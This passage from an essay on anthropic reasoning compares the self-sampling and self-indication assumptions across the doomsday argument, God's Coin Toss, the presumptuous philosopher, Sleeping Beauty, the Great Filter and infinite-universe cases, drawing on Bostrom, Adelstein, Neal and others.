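On this approach, Bostrom agrees with Olum about the person who has seen a low number but still disagrees with him about the person in the dark.

The last row of the table seems to violate Bayes' rule, which would move you from a credence of 0.5 in the dark to 0.99 when you see a low number, as in the first row. Bostrom replies that you have lost information as well as gained it. In the dark, you knew that your present observer-moment hadn't seen its room number, which is no longer true. The word "this" in "this observer-moment is in a low-numbered room" also refers to a different moment now. Your evidence with the light on therefore isn't just your old evidence plus the room number, and you don't have to update as if it were.

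That removes the inconsistency, but it exposes you to a pair of bets that can lose you money and can't gain you any. In the dark, you should be willing to pay 98 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, with a full refund if your room number turns out to be above ten. After seeing a low number, you should be willing to sell the same ticket for 51 cents. You would then lose 47 cents however the coin landed, while with a high number you would only get your money back. People who follow either of the other two rows avoid this loss because they update in the usual way.

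### Rejecting the doomsday argument as well

The reasoning about God's Coin Toss also applies to human history. If your reference class contains only people who know that they are among the first 200 billion, your birth rank fits a short future and a long one equally well, so the probability of the short future stays at 5%. In the supernova case, the star still has a 90% chance of exploding, whatever we plan to do afterwards. Since the theory doesn't use SIA, T1 and T2 also remain equally probable, so the physicists have a reason to run their experiment.

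Bostrom and Ćirković therefore reject both the doomsday argument and SIA. Their rejection of the doomsday argument is easy to miss because Bostrom defends it against many other objections. The mathematician Haggstrom (2022) describes him as favouring SSA over SIA, largely because of the presumptuous philosopher. That is accurate but incomplete, since the SSA he ends up with doesn't commit him to the doomsday conclusion. In *Papers by Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom calls the argument inconclusive, "although not for any trivial reason".

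The choice of reference class has to be limited, or you could get any answer you liked. In particular, you can't always restrict the class to people with exactly your evidence. *Anthropic Bias* illustrates this with three people in separate rooms. One theory says that two have black beards and one has a white beard, and the other says the reverse. If you have a black beard, your credence in the first theory should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. But if your class includes only black-bearded people, k/n is 1 on both theories, and your credence stays at 1/2.

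Cosmology has the same problem on a larger scale. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a big enough universe, a few deluded observers would get that reading even if the true value were 3.1. If your reference class contained only people who had seen exactly what you have seen, the measurement would not be evidence about the true temperature. Bostrom concludes that the class must include some people with different evidence, though it only needs to be slightly wider than the narrowest possible one.

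In God's Coin Toss, this leaves unexplained why people with white beards belong in your class but people in rooms 11 to 1,000 don't. Bostrom says that the members of a class must be relevantly similar, but he doesn't define what that means. He suggests that perhaps you should follow the rule that would give the right answer to the largest expected share of the people who apply it. People with white beards are still unsure which theory is true, so they can apply the same rule as you. People in the high-numbered rooms already know that the coin landed tails, so they have nothing left to infer. This would separate the cases in the way he wants, and it is less arbitrary than choosing the class by its results. But it depends on being able to tell when two people are following the same rule, which he admits is difficult, and he offers it only as a possibility worth exploring.

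Bostrom suspects that the choice of reference class will always be partly subjective, just as reasonable people can start with different priors about ordinary matters. Someone who puts all observers in one class, and accepts what follows about the supernova, may therefore keep believing the doomsday argument. Bostrom and Ćirković claim only that others may reject that choice and arguably should.

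## Later defences of self-indication and the remaining disagreements

### The philosopher's confidence

Later defenders of SIA mostly accept the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, calls it "a bullet that we should consider biting". He grants that it is a bad result, but compares it with the "repugnant conclusion" in population ethics, which holds that a large enough number of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller number of very good ones. Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion because they think the theories that avoid it have worse consequences, and Carlsmith suspects that the alternatives to SIA may also have worse consequences.

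In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, Adelstein (2024) doesn't find the presumptuous philosopher result especially counterintuitive. He imagines a googolplex of eggs (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros). On one hypothesis they all hatch into people, and on the other only a few million do. If you have hatched, you can reason that your egg would almost certainly have stayed shut on the second hypothesis, so the first is probably true. According to Adelstein, the only difference from the presumptuous philosopher's case is that here the people who never exist have eggs.

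But the egg analogy makes you a definite candidate for existence, which Bostrom denies you ever were. Adelstein tries to answer this objection with a version in which everyone spends a few seconds inside their egg, thinking about the two hypotheses, before any eggs hatch. The inference is then clearly right, but SSA supports it too, because a googolplex of observers exist on either hypothesis, and all of them hatch on one while hardly any hatch on the other. Adelstein argues that a few seconds of thought before birth can't affect how you should reason. A defender of SSA has to say that they can, because they determine whether the unhatched eggs ever contained observers. That is awkward if nobody remembers those seconds, but it isn't inconsistent, and the analogy won't persuade anyone who thinks that merely possible observers are irrelevant.

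In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) gives an argument that doesn't need candidates for existence. It concerns theories that agree about the size of the universe but disagree about the density of observers, like T3 and T4 in Bostrom and Ćirković's sequel. In the thought experiment, a dozen beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star, whichever theory is true. The ones in our sun notice a civilisation on Earth. This is ordinary evidence for T4 to them, because a given star is a trillion times more likely to have a civilisation nearby if T4 is true. We then talk to them until both sides know the same things. If we still think T3 and T4 are equally likely, we disagree by a trillion to one with beings who share all our evidence.

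Someone who rejects SIA can restore agreement by putting both kinds of being in one reference class. But if the star-beings are a small minority of all observers, they must then start by favouring T3, by the same reasoning as the doomsday argument, because T3 makes it less surprising that they don't live on a planet. If they are a large majority, SSA itself makes us favour T4, so whether the philosopher is right depends on how many beings live in stars. The density version of the thought experiment is therefore a weaker objection to SIA than it looks, although Olum's penalty on large universes doesn't apply to it. Neal thinks no clear conclusion is possible when the theories differ in the size of the universe, as T1 and T2 do.

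SSA can also lead to presumptuous conclusions. Adelstein imagines archaeologists who find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people once lived, similar enough to us to belong to our reference class. A philosopher tells them that their data must be wrong, because if so many people had lived before us, we would be unlikely to have been born so late. With one quadrillion of these people and about 100 billion others, SSA counts against the discovery by 10,000 to 1. Neal imagines a village of a hundred people who know that it is the highest in the world. They are initially undecided between a world population of a few million and one of a few billion, but SSA makes them a thousand times more confident in the smaller number than in the larger. Both cases count against putting everyone in one reference class, which Bostrom and Ćirković don't do. If your class contains only people who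 know that they live in modern times, SSA gives you no reason to doubt the archaeologists' evidence.

Carlsmith and Adelstein also point out that nobody should be certain of SIA. Suppose you are 90% confident of it and would otherwise think T1 and T2 equally likely. If you can average over principles of reasoning as you would over facts, your credence in T2 is about 95%, so the odds are 19 to 1 instead of a trillion to one. One experiment in favour of T1, with a one-in-a-million chance of error, would then make you prefer T1 by more than 50,000 to 1. It would also reduce your confidence in SIA from 90% to about 0.002%. A reasonable believer in SIA is therefore much less foolish than Bostrom's philosopher, but only because of the doubt, since SIA still implies odds of a trillion to one.

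### Avoiding the doomsday argument without SIA

Adelstein mainly argues that only SIA can block the doomsday argument, and that anyone who rejects SIA must accept strange predictions. Two of his examples are Bostrom's stories about Adam and Eve, who know that they are the first two people and that having a child would lead to billions of descendants. In one, a serpent assures them that they can embrace without risk, because Eve's pregnancy would make their early place in history extremely improbable. In the other, Adam doesn't feel like hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, and he waits, expecting the deer to come.

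Ćirković suggested in 2004 that Adam should instead expect something to stop the situation from arising, and so might doubt that he and Eve will embrace at all. Adelstein replies with a case in which the world faces few dangers except a device that will destroy it if a random number from 1 to 50 comes up 47. If survival would lead to a thousand times as many people, SSA with a single reference class for everyone raises the probability of a 47 from 2% to about 95%. A 47 is the most likely way for history to be short in this case, so there is no more plausible event to expect instead.

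SIA avoids these predictions because knowing that you came before the event cancels the boost. It still allows similar confidence about the past. If a long run of royal flushes in a poker game a century ago would have made the universe far more populous, SIA implies that the run probably happened. Adelstein compares this to believing that Caesar crossed the Rubicon because of the traces we find today. But everyone agrees that documents are evidence about Caesar, while the dispute is over whether your existence is evidence about the poker game.

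To show that rejecting SIA leads to the strange predictions, Adelstein describes an Adam who at first doesn't know who he is or when he lives. He thinks it equally likely that the first human will have no descendants and that there will be ten billion people in all. A voice from heaven then tells him that he is the first human. This was certain on the first hypothesis and had one chance in ten billion on the second, so he becomes almost sure that he will have no descendants. If God adds that He will make Eve, and through her billions of people, unless twenty fair coins all land heads, Adam should be about 99.99% confident that they all will.

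One objection is that Adam could never have been anybody else, so his being first wasn't a matter of chance. Adelstein answers that this confuses what could have happened with what Adam knew. Someone who believes that everything happens by necessity should still suspect cheating when an opponent gets ten royal flushes in a row.

Adam could also refuse to change his mind when he hears the voice. God's Coin Toss, with ten people on heads and a thousand on tails, shows what this costs. In the dark, your credence in heads is 0.5, and the chance that you will turn out to be in one of the first ten rooms is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505. If you keep your credence at 0.5 after seeing a low number, and drop it to zero after seeing a high one, your expected later credence is

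0.505 × 0.5 + 0.495 × 0 ≈ 0.25

Your credence is now 0.5, but you expect it to be half that on average once you have looked. This can't happen to someone who updates in the usual way, because their present credence equals the average of the credences they might have later. Your credence before you look does equal that average with SSA alone, where both are 0.5, and with SIA, where both are 0.01.

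Bostrom again answers that the reference class changes when you learn your room number. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2007), he defends the same approach for one person at different times. Researchers wake Beauty on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they also wake her on each of the next million days, erasing her memory every time. If she counts awakenings as SIA counts people, her credence in heads on waking is 1/1,000,002. If she starts at 1/2 and updates on learning that it is Monday, she becomes almost certain of heads, even if nobody has tossed the coin yet. Bostrom's "hybrid" model keeps her near 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. *Sleeping Beauty should remain pure* objects that learning this rules out 99.9999% of the situations she might have been in after tails, yet makes her no less confident of tails.

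Adelstein is therefore wrong that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument. But if you reject both, your credence must change in a direction you can predict, and the same change produces the losing pair of bets on God's Coin Toss. Bostrom explains why this change isn't a mistake in applying Bayes' rule, but not why Adam, who remembers everything he knew a moment ago and has only heard a voice, should treat the voice as irrelevant.

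### Birth rank and the Great Filter

Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, agreed with Bostrom that the presumptuous philosopher is unreasonable, but tried to defend SIA by denying that it leads to the philosopher's conclusion. Bostrom's objection assumes that you need to know your birth rank to offset the boost from SIA. Monton instead uses the fact that he was alone at a certain address in Lexington, Kentucky, during one minute on 9 April 2002. Somebody was equally likely to be there whether the human future is short or long. Given that somebody was, that person is a thousand times more likely to be Monton if the future is short, so the doomsday shift follows as before. If the same reasoning applies to T1 and T2, it cancels the boost and the physicists can run their experiment.

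Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, replied that Monton's argument depends on implicit knowledge of birth rank. Monton does stipulate that the same number of people have lived up to now in both futures, so he can infer from the date that he is early. However, Neal's general version suggests that rank isn't essential. The argument works with any group if you know its size and that you belong to it, such as the roughly one billion people born between the invention of nuclear weapons and the first Moon landing.

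Even if Monton is right about human history, his argument doesn't carry over to T1 and T2. However long human history lasts, it contains that minute in Lexington only once. But a universe with a trillion times as many planets should contain about a trillion times as many people whose surroundings match everything Monton knows about his own. The chance that a given observer fits the description is then the same on both theories, so nothing offsets SIA's shift toward the larger universe.

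SIA has a gloomy consequence of its own, which Grace (2010) derived in *SIA doomsday* by combining it with the idea of a Great Filter. Space near us looks dead, so at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely improbable. Hanson's *Very Bad News* explains Grace's argument with three possible worlds of three planets each. In each world, the filter stops two of the three planets. It comes before life in the first world, before intelligence in the second and before space colonisation in the third. One planet therefore reaches our stage in each of the first two worlds, and all three do in the third. SIA raises the probability that the filter is still ahead of us from 1/3 to 3/5. If the filter stops all but one planet in a billion, that probability is close to 1.

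*SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument* discusses why SIA escapes the original doomsday argument but not the one based on the great filter. Knowing your birth rank offsets the boost SIA gives to a longer human history, but SIA still favours a late filter, because it leaves many more civilisations at our stage than an early one. In her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), Grace found that SIA and one other principle reliably imply that we have underestimated the risk of extinction, while SSA implies this only with some parameters. An early reply, *SIA won't doom you*, objected that her argument ignores what we know about the age of the galaxy. The lack of any sign of other civilisations is also still hard to reconcile with SIA. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) argues that SIA favours a crowded universe, so its defenders need something that suppresses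 observers.

Adelstein accepts that SIA favours a late filter, all else being equal, and says that this may be bad news but isn't absurd, unlike the idea that someone could summon a deer. He also doubts that we are doomed, partly because SIA supports a universe with infinitely many people, which would contain the same number of people wherever the filter was. But such a universe would also contain the same number of people whether species usually die young or live for a long time. SIA would then no longer favour long histories, which it must do to cancel the doomsday shift.

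### Infinitely many observers

Bostrom's thought experiments usually stipulate a finite universe. Ćirković noticed in 2001 how much SIA depends on this. If a theory with a nonzero prior p implies N observers, and its only rival implies M, then

P(first theory | you exist) = pN / [pN + (1 − p)M]

As N grows without limit, this approaches 1 for any p above zero. SIA therefore rules out every finite universe if any infinite theory has a nonzero probability. If both theories are infinite, the formula gives infinity divided by infinity, so we can't choose between them by counting observers, even if one theory has a million observers in every galaxy and the other has one in every galaxy.

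Bostrom's 2007 paper applies this to a question cosmologists were trying to settle. On the standard model, with the simplest shape for space, the universe is finite if its energy density is above a critical value and infinite otherwise. Measurements put the density very close to that value. Reasoning in the style of SIA would give us "infinitely strong" evidence that the universe is infinite before any further measurement, and two centuries of contrary evidence wouldn't change our minds. This is harder to accept than trillion-to-one odds, which a few good experiments can overturn.

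Ćirković proposed a version of the presumptuous philosopher's case that compares densities of observers instead of totals, so that it also covers infinite universes. One theory implies 10^24 observers per cubic megaparsec, and the other implies 10^36. He thought the philosopher was obviously wrong to prefer the second theory, since that density seems to conflict with what we already observe. But such a conflict is ordinary evidence against the second theory, and SIA applies only when other things are equal.

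Densities may be more useful to SIA's defenders than to its critics. If you weight each theory by its number of observers per unit of volume, infinite universes are no longer automatically favoured, because their densities are finite. For finite universes, this is the same as combining SIA with Olum's penalty on size, since N × (1/V) is the density. It therefore still cancels the doomsday shift and leaves T1 and T2 equally probable. It doesn't help with T3 and T4, but there Neal's star-beings example supports the philosopher. Bostrom and Ćirković's complaint that Olum's penalty lacks a justification also applies to this rule.

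Adelstein accepts the infinite universe. He thinks SIA gives strong reason to believe that every possible person exists, because your existence would then be guaranteed. He notes that several views philosophers and physicists hold for other reasons might imply the same thing: David Lewis's view that all possible worlds are real, Max Tegmark's view that all mathematical structures are real, and belief in a good God who would create everyone. He adds that SSA has the opposite bias, favouring small reference classes and, in the extreme case, a world in which you are the only person.

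Carlsmith is less comfortable with SIA because it makes us certain that the universe is infinite and then can't compare infinite universes. But he points out that people still use expected utility theory and population ethics, which also break down with infinities. SSA has trouble here too, since any finite group is a vanishing share of an infinite population. These shared problems are a fair reason not to discard SIA at once, but SIA, unlike expected utility theory, implies that the universe is infinite.

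### Conditioning on all your evidence

Neal would replace both SSA and SIA with one rule, full non-indexical conditioning. You condition on the fact that somebody exists with all your memories, without adding that this person is you. The rule needs no reference class. Your memories include your birth rank r, and the probability that the person with rank r has all your other memories doesn't depend on how many people come later, so the doomsday shift never arises. In most cases the rule agrees with SSA and SIA together, because a universe with more people has more chances to produce someone with your memories. The rule fails in a universe so large that it must contain exact duplicates of you, because somebody with your memories then exists whichever theory is true. Neal sets such universes aside when he discusses the presumptuous philosopher.

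Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, add back what Neal leaves out. They condition on two things: that a person with exactly your memories exists, and that you are that person out of everyone in the reference class. If ε is the tiny chance that the person with your birth rank has the rest of your memories, the likelihood of a total population N is

ε × (1/N) if N is at least r, and 0 otherwise

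The factor 1/N comes from the doomsday argument. They say that it only "mildly" lowers the probability of very large populations, but it reduces the odds of 200 trillion people against 200 billion by a factor of a thousand. A factor of N appears only if you leave your birth rank out of the evidence, and adding the rank then brings in a second 1/N, which cancels the N.

In return, their method avoids the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. You can infer from your existence that observers probably arise somewhere, but not that they are common. Under Neal's rule, by contrast, with a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude, your existence would make you 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. They also require the reference class to be at least as large as the population you are asking about, which rules out Bostrom and Ćirković's way of escaping the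 doomsday argument.

Neal had objected that, by the same reasoning, someone who learned they were the last human alive would have to conclude that few people had lived before them. Brewer and colleagues accept this, but reply that any statistical method misleads a few of its users, and that the last survivor would know far more about the past than we know about the future. Adelstein's Adam has no such knowledge, so their method would make him confident of twenty heads.
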